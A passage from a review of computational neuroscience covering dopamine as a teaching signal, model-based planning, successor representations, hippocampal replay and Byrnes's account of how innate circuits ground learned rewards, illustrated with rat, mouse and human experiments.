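With a fixed α, this shouldn't happen. If a cue leads straight to a reward of 1 and α is 0.05, six trials in an hour bring the cue's value to 0.26, and sixty bring it to 0.95. Accounting for the lower value of the waiting period when gaps are long doesn't give the right proportions either. A theorist can make α grow with the time between rewards, but temporal-difference learning gives no reason why it should. In the retrospective model, the rule follows from the way the model learns. This is evidence against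 treating each trial as one unit of learning, but it doesn't refute the idea that dopamine carries a prediction error.

### What else dopamine might be teaching

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, tracked the face and body movements of untrained, head-fixed mice as they learned a task in which a reward followed a cue after a delay. The size of a mouse's early dopamine responses to the reward correlated with how its behaviour developed, but not with the growth of anything that looked like the cue's value. On the standard account, mice with larger early responses should have been quicker to assign value to the cue.

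If dopamine carries the error, it should affect behaviour, because an actor-critic agent uses the same error to train both its policy and its value function. But Coddington and colleagues proposed that dopamine sets the *rate* at which the animal adjusts its policy, and that the error comes from somewhere else. In the update rule, dopamine would then be part of the learning rate α instead of the error δ. If δ is −0.2 and α is 0.1, the update is −0.02. Extra dopamine would change the update to −0.04 if it doubled α, but to +0.03 if it added 0.5 to δ.

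Steinberg's results seem to support the view that dopamine carries δ, because a signal that only sped up learning should have made the rats give up sooner once the sugar stopped. However, Coddington and colleagues matched their stimulation to natural dopamine responses. When Steinberg's team withheld the sugar, they stimulated the neurons for three seconds at a time and didn't measure how much dopamine this released in the behaving rats. Very strong stimulation might have effects that ordinary dopamine bursts don't.

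Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, may have little to do with value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail followed an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the mouse did and what it usually did after that sound. If the tendency to go left after a high tone has a strength of 0.2 and the mouse goes left, the error is 0.8, and the tendency gets stronger whether or not the mouse gets a reward.

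A learner with only this signal would become increasingly likely to repeat whatever it had done, including its mistakes. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore think the signal works alongside the ordinary reward prediction error, which gets the mouse to make the right choice often enough for that choice to become a habit. The signal also suggests another explanation for why overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Daw and colleagues attributed this to an out-of-date stored value, but the rats may instead have been repeating an action that had no stored value.

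Dopamine neurons also respond to stimuli that are merely new. Schultz and colleagues already knew that this response usually lasts for only a few presentations. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found the same response to neutral cues in mice. They connected it to *latent inhibition*, in which an animal is slow to learn that a familiar cue predicts something, because the cue has so far predicted nothing.

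The standard account can explain this by counting novelty as a small reward, like the bonus that led Sutton and Barto's agent to look for a shortcut. It is harder to explain why dopamine surged in Costa and colleagues' rats when two familiar sounds came in the wrong order. A bonus could explain that too, but it would have to depend on the predictions of the animal's world model, so dopamine would no longer be a purely model-free signal.

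In three experiments from *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats received dopamine stimulation while they learned which events followed which, with or without a reward. The rats learned what followed the cues, but the cues didn't gain any value of their own.

Steinberg's result fits both explanations, because a rat would go to the port whether it had learned "the light means sugar" or "the light is good." An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the sugar unappealing after the stimulation and testing whether the light still attracts the rats.

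If dopamine trains many kinds of predictions, different parts of the brain must either receive different errors or use the same error differently. Byrnes's many predictors, each with its own dopamine signal, partly fit this requirement. But they predict things the brainstem can check, such as pain, and it isn't obvious how the brainstem would detect that two neutral sounds came in the wrong order.

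### A learning algorithm that the brain learns

The psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, with food under one object in each pair. He replaced each pair with a new one after six tries. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs, they needed only one try. If there was food under the first object they chose, they stuck with it, and if there wasn't, they switched to the other.

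No single α can describe these monkeys, because they got better at learning. To explain this kind of improvement, Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) that dopamine slowly changes the synapses of the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it over many similar problems. In their account, this network can eventually solve a new problem of the same sort through its activity alone, with no further change to its synapses.

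They showed this with an artificial recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and so can carry information from one moment to the next. At each step the network received its current observation, its last action and the last reward. They trained it on a family of problems with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm driven by reward prediction errors, then froze all its weights. The frozen network still learned new problems, including a version of Harlow's, because its activity carried information about which recent actions had been rewarded. In another task it behaved as though it were using a model, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free.

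If the brain works like this, "the brain's learning algorithm" could mean either the slow rule that changes synapses or the quick procedure that the trained network runs, which might look nothing like that rule. A psychologist who estimates someone's learning rate from 20 rounds of a card game may be measuring the quick procedure, or some mixture of the two. The same is true of dopamine recordings, because dopamine neurons would receive predictions from a network that has already taken in the latest information.

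Some evidence suggests that the dopamine signal reflects up-to-date predictions. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) let rats fill up on food and then presented a cue that had predicted food. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, before the rats could learn from experience that the food following it was now worth little to them. A stored value shouldn't change that fast. But it made no difference whether the rats had filled up on the predicted food or a different one, so their brains may just have responded less to all food cues when they weren't hungry, which would require only a simple model.

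Wang and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from simulations, which show that a network can learn to learn but don't prove that the prefrontal cortex does. One test would be to train an animal on many problems of the same kind, block further changes to its prefrontal synapses, and give it a new problem of that kind. If it still learned in one or two tries, the quick algorithm would have to be in the activity of its neurons.

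The answer would also affect what someone needs to know to copy the brain. According to Wang and colleagues, training produces the quick algorithm, so an engineer could get it by applying the slow rule to a suitable range of problems. A neuroscientist who worked out how the prefrontal cortex solves Harlow's task might then be describing something the monkey learned, without knowing the rule by which it learned.

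## Choosing by looking ahead

After enough practice, Harlow's monkeys could learn a new problem from one try, but an animal that plans can sometimes change its choice without any new tries. To test for this, an experimenter lets an animal learn a task, then changes either what an outcome is worth or which actions lead to it. The experimenter then watches the animal's next choice before it can experience the new result. An animal that relies only on stored values should choose as before in both cases.

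### Spoiling the food

The lever-pressing experiments behind the 2005 proposal of two controllers made the food less valuable to the rats, a method psychologists call *outcome devaluation*. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. A rat presses the left lever for one flavour of pellet and the right lever for another. The experimenter pairs one flavour with illness away from the levers, then lets the rat press both levers without giving it any pellets. A rat that knows which lever leads to which pellet will mostly avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness, whereas one that has only lost its appetite, or noticed that the pellets have stopped, will press both levers less.

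An experimenter can test whether an animal chooses by looking ahead with just one lever, if the test controls for hunger. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice earned a flavoured drink by pressing a lever. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. They drank about the same amount both times, but mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

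The habits that rats form after long training don't erase what they know about the outcome of an action. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that had pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, grain or sugar, for so long that they kept pressing after it had become unappealing. Other rats had the same training plus a single session in which the other kind of pellet arrived instead. When the experimenters then made the original pellet unappealing, these rats pressed less, so they must still have known that the lever used to bring it.

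Long training does not always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just drunk alcohol pressed a lever for alcohol less, even after at least 100 sessions. A likely reason is that the lever delivered alcohol according to the number of presses, so pressing faster always brought more. Experimenters who want to produce habits usually make the reward available only after an unpredictable wait, so most extra presses achieve nothing.

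Damage to the prelimbic cortex stops rats from adjusting when a food loses its appeal, but inflammation elsewhere can stop them from forming habits. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reports that rats with inflammation in the upper inner striatum still adjusted after training that normally produces a habit. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, inflammation in part of the substantia nigra impaired habit learning, but the rats still chose correctly between two levers when one food had lost its appeal. Habits and planning therefore seem to depend on partly different tissue. But inflammation can disturb a circuit in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell what each piece of tissue normally does.

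### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields little data, because the animal starts to learn from the missing food as soon as the test begins. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a *two-step task* that repeats a similar test on every trial (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

Seventeen people did 201 trials each. On each trial, they chose between two options labelled with Tibetan characters. One option led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. On either screen, they then chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning, but the odds of reaching each screen from the first choice never changed.

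To keep the sums short, suppose each screen has a single value, and both are worth 0.5. A player picks option 1, which usually leads to pink, but lands on blue and wins. With a learning rate of a half, blue rises to 0.75. A planner then calculates

$$\text{option 1: } 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$\text{option 2: } 0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.675$$

and switches to option 2, the more reliable way to reach blue. A simple model-free learner credits option 1 with the win, raises its stored value from 0.5 to 0.75, and picks it again.

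| What happened after option 1 | Planner's value for option 1 | Planner's value for option 2 | Planner's next choice | Model-free learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | 0.675 | 0.575 | Option 1 | Option 1 |
| Usual screen, no win | 0.325 | 0.425 | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Rare screen, win | 0.575 | 0.675 | Option 2 | Option 1 |
| Rare screen, no win | 0.425 | 0.325 | Option 1 | Option 2 |

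The players used both methods. Fourteen of the 17 tended to repeat a first choice after a win. For 10 of the 17, the effect of a win depended on whether they had reached the usual screen or the rare one, as it should for a planner. Seven people showed both effects. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

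The players did the task in a brain scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a rough measure of neural activity. Activity in the ventral striatum followed a mixture of model-free and model-based errors, and the model-based share was larger in people who planned more. If dopamine neurons sent the ventral striatum a purely model-free error, its activity should have followed only the model-free errors. The scanner can't distinguish dopamine from other inputs to the striatum, so part of the signal may have come from the cortex. Daw and colleagues suggested that a critic that uses the world model might train a model-free actor. The actor would then store the actions selected by planning and could repeat them later without planning.

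### Learners that look like planners

Players had little to gain from planning in this task. When Akam and colleagues simulated it, a planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, and a player who chose at random on 50%. People planned anyway, but animals tend to give up on effortful strategies that bring little extra reward. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which each option led to its usual screen 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these odds swapped from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

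Unfortunately, the change also makes it easier to succeed without planning. A player could pick option 1 after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and option 2 otherwise. This fixed rule produces the planner's choice in every row of the table. A model-free learner can acquire the rule without predicting where an option leads, by treating each combination of color and outcome, such as "I just won on blue", as a separate state and learning which option does best in each.

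A more sophisticated learner keeps track of which screen is probably the good one currently and has a favourite option for each case. Its choices looked very similar to the planner's in both versions of the task. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the simulated choices, but that works only if a researcher thinks to include the non-planning model. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* adds working memory and repeating past actions to the list of strategies that can look like planning.

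A planner can also be mistaken for a model-free learner. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task*, suspected that this had happened to some players who planned with the wrong model. For example, a player might wrongly believe that where each option leads keeps changing, and give a weight of 0.8 to the latest trip. After option 1 leads to blue, this player puts its chance of leading to blue again at 86%. If that trip ended in a win, option 1 is now worth 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.75 = 0.715, compared with 0.675 for option 2, so the player repeats option 1. The player would match the model-free learner in the other three rows as well.

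In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare told players stories that explained the rare screens, to give them a better model of the task. Twenty-one people played a version about magic carpets and 24 played one about spaceships. They concluded that people with fuller instructions chose mainly by planning, with little or no simple model-free influence. This supports their suspicion about earlier players. But a good story might also persuade people to plan when they otherwise wouldn't, so we can't attribute all of the 61% in the original experiment to confusion.

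A better task design can rule out some of the simpler strategies that look like planning. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task that occasionally reversed which option usually led where. After a reversal, a fixed rule that links the location of the last win to the next choice stops working, while a planner only has to update its model. The paper concludes that this frontal region predicts the coming state and that model-based choices depend on it.

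Other work casts doubt on the idea that planning and stored values compete as separate systems. Moran, Keramati and colleagues found in *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* that inferences from a model can determine which stored value gets credit for a reward. A choice based on that value would look model-free, even though the brain had used its model to learn that value.

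### The successor representation

A learner can avoid most of the work of planning by remembering where it usually ends up. The *successor representation* is a table that gives, for each state, the expected number of future visits to every state, with later visits discounted. If *T* holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's current policy, the table is

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

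*I* counts the state the agent is in now, *T* covers the next step, *T²* the step after that, and so on. As *Reward Bases* explains, the learner gets the value of every state by multiplying this table, *M*, by a list of each state's reward, *r*, so *V = Mr*.

Suppose someone always sees a picture of a boot, then a cup, then a fish, and gets 10 points with the fish. If γ is 0.9, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

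The top row is for the boot. The boot counts for 1, the cup is one step away and counts for 0.9, and the fish is two steps away and counts for 0.81. Since the fish brings 10 points, the boot is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the fish later brings only 1 point, the boot's value drops to 0.81 as soon as the learner repeats the multiplication.

This method falls between storing values and planning. Like a planner, the learner can respond at once to a change in reward, but it doesn't search through possible futures. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that it can learn the table by temporal-difference learning. The prediction error is then in how often each state will occur, rather than in how much reward will follow.

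*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that exposes the method's weakness. Participants learn two picture sequences that end in different rewards. For example, boot, cup, fish brings 10 points, and hat, key, bird brings 1. The participants then see both sequences again, starting from the second picture. In one condition the points have swapped, so the fish brings 1 and the bird brings 10. In the other, the last pictures have swapped, so the cup leads to the bird and the key leads to the fish. Finally, the participants choose between the boot and the hat, and the hat is now the right answer in both conditions.

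| What changed | Stored values | Successor representation | Search through a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points | Boot | Hat | Hat |
| The last pictures | Boot | Boot | Hat |

After the last pictures swap, the boot's row still has 0.81 under the fish, and the fish is still worth 10 points. The learner won't update that row until it starts from the boot again, so it makes the wrong choice.

The table also depends on the agent's current habits. In the maze from the start of this report, a rat that always takes the best turn goes left at A and would go right at C. If the food in C's left-hand box rises from 2 to 9, a planner calculates that turning right at A is now worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A rat with a successor representation still values that turn at 2.7, because its table records no visits to that box.

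According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found that people do have difficulty with these kinds of changes. This suggests that people use something like a successor representation at least sometimes, though careless planning might lead to similar mistakes.

Most of the classic tests can't distinguish this method from planning. In the two-step example, the table's rows for the two options would contain 0.7 and 0.3. Multiplying each row by the values of the screens and adding the results gives 0.575 and 0.675, the same values the planner computes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that the brain might produce seemingly model-based choices with much the same machinery it uses for model-free learning.

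### The hippocampus and replay

Versions of the two-step task for rats let experimenters interfere with the brain as well as observe it. In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) trained rats to choose one of two ports with a nose poke. Each choice usually opened a particular water port and occasionally the other. The rats mostly chose as planners would, but their choices became less model-based when the researchers silenced the upper part of the hippocampus with the drug muscimol.

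This is the most direct evidence that the hippocampus takes part in planning, but there are two reasons for caution. Rats need a lot of practice at this task, which gives them time to learn one of the substitutes for planning. And a region can be necessary for planning without doing the looking ahead. For example, *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex also makes rats less model-based. But *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* concludes that the values in this region help a rat learn from the last outcome and don't directly guide its next choice.

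Evidence from people agrees with the rat experiment. *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* (Vikbladh, 2019) tested patients with hippocampal damage and concluded that planning and memory for places rely on a shared mechanism in the hippocampus.

Recordings of the hippocampus suggest how it might help an animal choose by looking ahead. It contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses or sleeps, these cells sometimes fire in a quick sequence, as if the rat were running along a route. This *replay* can run forward from where the rat is, backward along the way it came, or through a different place.

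Forward replay looks like planning, but the rat might also use replay to correct its stored values ahead of time, as a Dyna agent does with its simulated steps, so that it has nothing left to work out when it reaches the junction. It would then have to choose which of its many memories to replay. *Exploring replay* describes a theory by Mattar and Daw in which each possible replay's score is the product of two numbers, gain and need. *Gain* is the extra reward the animal would get on each visit to a place if the replay improved its choice there. *Need* is how often it expects to visit that place, with later visits discounted.

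Suppose the rat in the maze has just found the door at B shut and has cut the value of B from 4 to 0. Its stored value for turning left at A is still 3.6. If it replays that turn, the value drops to 0, so next time it turns right and gets 2.7 instead of nothing, a gain of 2.7. If the rat is about to start another run from A, the need is at least 1 and replaying the turn is very useful. If the rat will never see the maze again, the need is 0 and the replay is useless. Replaying the best turn at C is also useless, because the rat would take that turn anyway.

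The theory predicts backward replay after a surprise, when the gain is highest just behind the animal, and forward replay before a run, when the need is highest just ahead. In recordings by Diba and Buzsáki, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run along a track, and 395 of 464 backward sequences came after one. Ambrose and colleagues found that a larger reward led to more backward replay but had little effect on forward replay. In another experiment, rats that had received shocks at one end of a track replayed the path there and then stayed away. This makes sense if replay also helps an animal decide where not to go.

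The theory explains all this with few assumptions, but most of these results were already known when Mattar and Daw proposed it. It also doesn't explain how a rat could calculate the gain, which requires knowing how a replay would change its behaviour before doing the replay. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* avoids this problem by choosing memories according to how often the animal has had an experience and how the places connect. In simulations, an agent that chose memories this way learned almost as well as one that used the gain.

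Replay may also serve a purpose other than planning. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful, as the theory predicts. But after learning the result, they tended to replay paths they had visited less often recently. Need should usually favour familiar paths, so Wimmer and colleagues think this later replay protects memories that might otherwise fade.

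### How far ahead people look

An animal that searches through possible futures has to stop somewhere, because the number of futures grows very quickly. In four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares, for example, there are 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32, or about 45 million, ways to play the first five moves.

People manage with much less. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes a computer model of people who had practised this game for hours. Like many game-playing programs, the model picks a promising position, evaluates every legal move from there, and repeats. Fitting it to the players' choices gave an average of 636 repetitions, which amounts to looking about five moves ahead. Nobody can consciously picture 636 positions before a move, so this number describes a program that plays like these people and may not describe what happened in their heads. A simpler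 model with a shallower search seems to be enough to describe how people play a game that is new to them.

*Planning depth*, the number of steps a person looks ahead, also varies with the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path on a phone screen to collect a set of gems without crossing the same point twice. Heading for the nearest gem each time solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where people had to plan as many as eight gems ahead. People adapted their depth to the puzzle. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the demands of the environment affect how much people rely on planning in a two-stage task.

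*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* proposes how the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus might do this together. Its model is a recurrent network like the one Wang and colleagues trained, which can learn new problems without changing its weights, but it can also imagine a route before moving. Imagining takes time that the network could have spent moving, but it is quicker and safer than trying a bad route. The network's behaviour resembled people's in a maze task, and its imagined routes resembled replay in rats.

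A resemblance like this is encouraging, but other models might produce it too. The model also predicts something more specific: replaying a route should make an animal more likely to take it if the replay leads somewhere good, and less likely if it leads somewhere bad. An experimenter could test this by interrupting replays of one route and not another.

### Several mechanisms under one name

Two findings are hard to reconcile with a single planner in the hippocampus that an animal uses for all model-based choice. Damage to such a planner should abolish model-based choice in every test, but Corbit and Balleine found in 2000 that hippocampal damage has almost no effect on lever-press devaluation. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, rats ran back from random places to a home that never moved. When the experimenters silenced the hippocampus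 with muscimol, the rats still took new routes home that were about as short as usual. They may have been heading for familiar landmarks, which would take much less planning than a maze does.

"Model-based" is better understood as describing an animal's ability to use what it knows about consequences before it has experienced them. The animal might do this by searching at the moment of choice, by correcting its stored values during an earlier rest, or by multiplying a table of likely destinations by their current rewards. The brain probably does more than one of these. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports that replay between tasks is related to how well people later change their plans, so some of the work that looks like planning may be done before the choice begins.

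Experimenters could separate these mechanisms by changing where a later action leads, as in the picture experiment, and testing some animals immediately and others after a rest. An animal that searches when it chooses should succeed immediately, while one that relies on replay should need the rest and should fail if the experimenters disrupt replay during the rest.

Byrnes's modest claim is compatible with any of these results, because it requires only that the brain uses its model to help make decisions. His doubt that the brain has a built-in procedure for simulating the future step by step is also still reasonable, because the clearest evidence of deep search comes from people playing games and solving puzzles, who could have learned to search just as they learned the rules.

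## Where rewards come from and what they make an agent want

An animal that looks ahead still needs a way to tell good futures from bad ones. This is fairly easy to explain for food and injury, because innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can detect sugar on the tongue or damage to the skin. But people also plan around friendships and careers, and we can't have evolved innate detectors for those.

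### How an innate circuit could respond to a scientist

In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and he thinks the shame would come largely from innate circuits that produce a negative reward. Those circuits contain no concept of a scientist. His cortex learned that concept during his lifetime, so the genome couldn't connect it to a circuit for shame in advance. Marblestone calls this a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for.

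Byrnes's solution relies on **Thought Assessors**, his name for the many predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, that he places in and around the striatum. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict a single innate reaction, such as crying or running away. Innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem then respond to the prediction.

A simple assessor could add up its inputs and adjust its weights whenever its forecast is wrong:

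$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s - p)\,x_i$$

Here *x* is the activity of each input neuron, *w* is its weight, *p* is the forecast, *s* is the actual reaction, and η sets the size of the correction. Byrnes's proposal requires only a mechanism that works roughly like this.

Suppose one of a child's neurons is active when she thinks about wasps and another when she thinks about the garden. An assessor forecasts pain, both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5. When a wasp stings her in the garden, the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. She then spends a painless afternoon in the garden, where the forecast of 0.5 is too high, so the garden weight falls to 0.25. After a second sting and two more painless afternoons, the wasp weight is about 0.63 and the garden weight about 0.09.

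From then on, the thought of a wasp produces a forecast of pain. Innate circuits can respond to the forecast by speeding up her heart and producing a negative reward, although they don't represent wasps. The same thing happens if she only considers poking a wasps' nest, so the forecast can count against the plan before she carries it out.

### Why a joke is like a tickle

According to Marblestone, laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, which lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing without much risk. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger, such as a tickle or a playful swipe, but no other reason to expect serious trouble. Marblestone reports that researchers have found such circuits in experiments with tickled rats.

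For a baby, peekaboo meets both conditions. As the child grows up, her assessors learn to forecast danger and safety from more abstract things, including social threats and confusion. Suppose a friend calls her cooking a war crime. An insult usually predicts some danger, but this friend predicts safety, so her innate circuits receive much the same forecasts as they did during tickling, and she laughs. If her new boss made the same remark, her assessors might not forecast safety, and she wouldn't laugh, or at least not for the same reason.

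Laughter can train other predictions. Neurons that are often active when a person laughs come to predict play and friendliness, and some of them may represent a particular friend. Thinking about him could then set off innate social reactions, even though the genome contains no information about that friend.

For this to work, the innate circuits must react correctly to a few simple things from the start. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how an infant might build on such a start. The model has an innate detector for one object setting another in motion, and it labels the likely source of the motion as a hand. Once it can recognise hands, it learns to infer where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look toward their hands. This makes the general idea believable, but getting from gaze to friendship would take much more learning.

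### Rats that rush toward a salty lever

A rat experiment gives the clearest example of an animal combining a learned forecast with an innate need. In Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), a metal lever popped out of a wall while a sound played, and then a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

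After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two chemicals that produce the signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, grasped and nibbled it within a few seconds, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

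A stored value can't explain this. If the lever had a value of −3, a model-free rat would need to taste the salt again, and like it, before that value rose. A general boost to the rat's motivation wouldn't raise it either, since doubling −3 gives −6. The rats' brains must have combined the knowledge that this lever meant salt with the body's new need for it.

Later that day, the experimenters gave the rats the salt again, and this time the rats showed signs of enjoying it. Yet the lever was no more attractive to them than before the tasting. After their sodium levels recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal.

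Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the rats' experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for them to treat another lever as attractive. But earlier experiments found a similar effect without levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter. When they first became short of sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter taste on its own.

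In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the rats' assessors forecast salt in the same way whether or not the rats needed it. Innate circuits would turn this forecast into a negative reward when the body had enough sodium and a positive one when it didn't. The rule must be innate because the rats had had no chance to learn it, and it makes sense for evolution to supply it, since a lack of salt can kill. (Byrnes has withdrawn an earlier explanation, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he says contains lots of mistakes.)

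Other theories also fit, including Berridge's in *From prediction error to incentive salience* (2012). Berridge separates reward into learning, motivation and pleasure, and argues that most computational models cover only learning. On his view, the brain recalculates how much an animal wants something each time the animal meets a cue, using what the animal has learned and its body's current state.

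*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* instead gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a "drive", which measures how far the body is from its proper state. Suppose the right sodium level is 100, a mouthful of salt adds 10, and the reward is the fall in the drive. At a level of 100, the mouthful brings a reward of −10, but at 80 it brings +10. This explains why the taste changes from bad to good. The lever changed before the rats had tasted anything, and explaining that requires a learner that also predicts which taste is coming.

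Dopamine neurons respond to salt according to the body's need for sodium. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt normally reduced these neurons' activity in rats. After the rats lost sodium, salt produced peaks of activity even larger than those the researchers had previously seen for sugar.

But the innate rule can't be completely fixed. Greenwood and colleagues found that a single day of drinking salt water changed how much rats liked salt afterwards (*Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, 2014).

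### Thirsty rats that ignore sugar water

Another experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, seems to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water is better for thirst. Rats that had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever.

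Byrnes thinks the difference is how soon the outcome arrives. The salt came immediately after its lever had been out for eight seconds, while the rats in the other experiment had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of specific bodily reactions fade within seconds or after a few intermediate steps, but the forecast of overall value reaches much further back. Someone might spell-check a job application because getting the job will impress a person she loves, but clicking the spell-check button doesn't make her heart race.

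The rats' behaviour supports this to some extent. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever after eating their fill, but no longer opened the flap much. The smell of food behind the flap might have caused this difference, but a follow-up study in 1995 also found that a change in hunger affected actions close to the food more directly than earlier ones.

Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the fruit, and gagged when he put it in his mouth.

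Byrnes's explanation is sensible, though he proposed it after seeing the results. An experimenter could test it by adding a delay and a few extra steps between the salt lever and the salt. If Byrnes is right, rats newly short of sodium should then show much less interest in the lever.

### Singing birds, flies and lonely mice

Reward can also depend on something an animal has learned. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that dopamine neurons in its brain respond according to whether a note is closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are much weaker.

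This shows that the brain can produce a reward-like signal by comparing the bird's performance with a memory, and can turn the signal down when practice is over. Marblestone thinks the comparison is something like a Thought Assessor. But a circuit can compare two sounds without forecasting an innate reaction, so the result shows that learned knowledge can influence reward, but not that it does so in the way Byrnes proposes.

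Fruit flies are better evidence that a brain can have many separate teaching signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. By contrast, most of the dopamine neurons that Schultz and colleagues recorded in monkeys responded to food and drink in much the same way. Byrnes's account requires specialised signals as well as the general one, and flies at least show that evolution has produced such a system.

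Studies in mice suggest that the hypothalamus takes part in social motivation. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified a circuit there that makes isolation unpleasant, so a lonely mouse seeks company and interacts more when it finds it. David Anderson's lab at Caltech found a different circuit that combines a drive to mate with social contact. Both results fit the idea that innate circuits motivate social behaviour. However, a mouse could recognise company by smell or touch, and neither result shows the hypothalamus responding to anything like the learned concept of a friend.

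No experiment seems to have traced one of Byrnes's forecasts from a learned concept, through an assessor, to an innate circuit and the reward it produces. Nobody has counted the assessors or shown that human shame or kindness depends on them. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly might take very large brain-mapping projects.

The salt experiment would be a good place to start. Robinson and Berridge looked for Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons, in rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium. Fos rose most in the front half of the inner shell of the nucleus accumbens. Byrnes thinks some assessors are in that shell. Experimenters could silence candidate neurons there when the lever appears. The rats should still show in some other way that they expect salt, but a lack of sodium should no longer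 make the lever attractive.

### Reward, value and goals

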